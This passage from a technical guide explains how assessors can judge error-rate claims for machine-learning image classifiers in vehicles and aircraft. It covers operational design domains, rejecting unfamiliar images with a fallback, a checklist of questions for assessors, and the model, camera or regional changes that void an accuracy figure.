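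Stating the expected distribution of conditions is more useful than only listing the permitted ones, because an assessor can then compare the test images with a specific mix, such as 15% night and 5% fog. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) requires the operational design domain (ODD) of a machine-learning component to contain both the range and the distribution of each parameter. EASA uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the machine-learning component and calls those of the whole system the "operational domain".

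Werner and colleagues also note that aviation has no certification process for such systems yet, and that EASA sets objectives without prescribing methods for meeting them. An applicant has to propose a method and persuade the authority that it is good enough.

### Can rejecting unfamiliar images replace testing on them?

Nobody can collect test images of every condition. Some engineers therefore propose that a system recognise unfamiliar images while running, ignore the classifier's answer for them, and switch to a safe fallback such as slowing down or alerting a person. On this view, the safety case needs an error rate only for familiar images. BSI's example includes a simple version, in which a program rejects images that are too dark or noisy or show signs of camera damage, and can then trigger a safe state.

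Rejecting unfamiliar images can protect against conditions that no one thought to list, and it doesn't require the system to identify what an image shows. A car can often respond by slowing down, with little inconvenience. For a delivery robot that can safely stop on the pavement for a minute, a good detector may improve safety more than another thousand test images would.

But some systems have no safe fallback, or have one only some of the time. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Handing control to a person fails if nobody is there, and the draft Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. How long the problem lasts also matters. A car can ignore one spoiled frame, but in a fog bank the detector may reject every image for ten minutes, possibly in every car on the road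 at once.

A calculation shows how much depends on the fallback. Suppose 2% of signs are unfamiliar, and the classifier mislabels 30% of them and 0.2% of familiar signs. Suppose also that a detector rejects 80% of the unfamiliar signs and 5% of the familiar ones, and that within each group it rejects correctly and incorrectly labelled signs at the same rate.

| | Share of all signs |
|---|---|
| Errors without the detector | 0.80% |
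| Errors on accepted signs with the detector | 0.31% |
| Signs sent to the fallback | 6.5% |

The detector prevents errors on 0.49% of signs but triggers the fallback on 6.5%. If more than about 7.5% (0.49 divided by 6.5) of fallbacks end in something as dangerous as a missed sign, the system is safer without the detector. Three-quarters of fallbacks are false alarms on familiar signs, so a lower false alarm rate would help a great deal.

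The 80% is itself a claim about performance on unfamiliar images, so the team needs a sample of such images to support it. The detector was supposed to make that sample unnecessary. The team can test the detector on conditions kept out of training, but a result for snow is weak evidence about electric scooters. Detectors that use the classifier's confidence also tend to accept confident mistakes, so the assumption that they reject right and wrong answers equally often may be too optimistic.

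Relying on detection is therefore justified only if the fallback remains available for as long as the problem lasts and doesn't depend on the same network. The team must also have measured how often the fallback leads to harm, and tested the detector on several kinds of unfamiliar image not used to design it. Otherwise, the team needs labelled results for the operating condition in question, or has to keep the system out of that condition. Keeping it out also requires a detector, but detecting fog with a visibility sensor is much easier than detecting everything unfamiliar.

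### An assessor's questions

EASA's conference paper suggests questions for authorities about a system's intended use, data, validation and monitoring. The list below covers only the error rate. Each answer on the right is a reason to refuse the figure until the developers correct the problem.

| Question | Answer that should block acceptance |
|---|---|
| What is the highest error rate the system can tolerate, and why? | There is no number, or the developers chose it after seeing the result |
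| Which version did the team test, and on what hardware? | A research version, before compression or conversion for the car |
| Where, when and with which camera did the team record the images? | Nobody knows, or the camera differs and nobody has compared the two |
| Do any places, drives or patients occur in both training and test sets? | The team split single frames at random, or the records are missing |
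| Could a supplier's pre-training data include the test images? | The supplier won't answer, and the test uses old public images |
| Did anyone add or remove test images after seeing the classifier's answers? | Yes, and no untouched random sample remains |
| Did the team use the test set to choose a model or threshold? | Yes, and it has no second test set |
| What are the error rates for each condition and each dangerous confusion? | Only the overall accuracy is available |
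| Where do the operating shares come from? | The team took them from the test set |
| Is the upper limit of the interval below the tolerable rate? | Only the estimate is below it |
| Which conditions in the ODD have no test images? | There is no list, or the listed gaps have no remedy |
| Does the rate apply to frames or to whole approaches? | The team multiplied frame error rates as if they were independent |
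| What happens to images that the system rejects? | The team left them out of the score and did not test the fallback |
| Which result in operation would withdraw the figure? | None, or the team will act only if a shift monitor raises an alarm |

An assessor should ask for the underlying records as well as the answers. Tracing 50 random test images to their drives and repeating the error count in one stratum takes perhaps a day. An unusually high accuracy figure needs closer checking, since it may come from leakage between the training and test data.

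### Changes that void the figure

An accuracy figure applies to one classifier, one way of producing images and one range of conditions. If any of these changes, the figure doesn't support the claim unless the team shows that the change doesn't matter.

| Change | Examples | Minimum check before using a figure again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining, compression, a new confidence threshold | Repeat the whole test, with new images if the old results guided the change |
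| Camera | New sensor, lens, mounting position or image-processing software | Test both cameras on the same objects, then on a random sample from the new one |
| Region | New country, or motorways instead of city streets | Label a random sample from the new region and review the labelling rules |
| Season | First winter, low sun, leaves in front of signs | Test on images from that season and update the operating shares |
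| Use of the label | Automatic braking instead of a warning | Recalculate the tolerable error rate |

Compressing a network to run on a smaller computer is a model change, though developers may regard it as purely technical, because it can change the network's answers on borderline images. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle, and to evaluate their effect on the safety requirements. Equal overall accuracy isn't enough, since the compressed network may confuse different classes.

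When a team changes cameras, mounting the old and new ones on the same car gives a more precise comparison than testing them separately. Suppose both cameras record the same 2,000 signs. The classifier misses 16 signs with both cameras, 4 only with the old one and 15 only with the new one. The miss rates are 1.0% for the old camera and 1.55% for the new one, and their confidence intervals overlap. But if the cameras were equally good, the 19 signs on which they differ would split 15 to 4 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time. The new camera is therefore probably worse, and the team shouldn't use the old camera's accuracy figure for it.

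Sometimes the team can reuse part of the evidence. If a fleet moves to a foggier area where the signs, roads and fog are otherwise like those in the test set, the error rate measured in each condition still applies, and the team only has to update each condition's share of operation. For the warning system, raising fog from 5% to 20% of operation and lowering clear weather to 65% gives an overall error rate of 0.65 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.20 × 8% = 2.03%, which exceeds the 2% limit even though the classifier hasn't changed.
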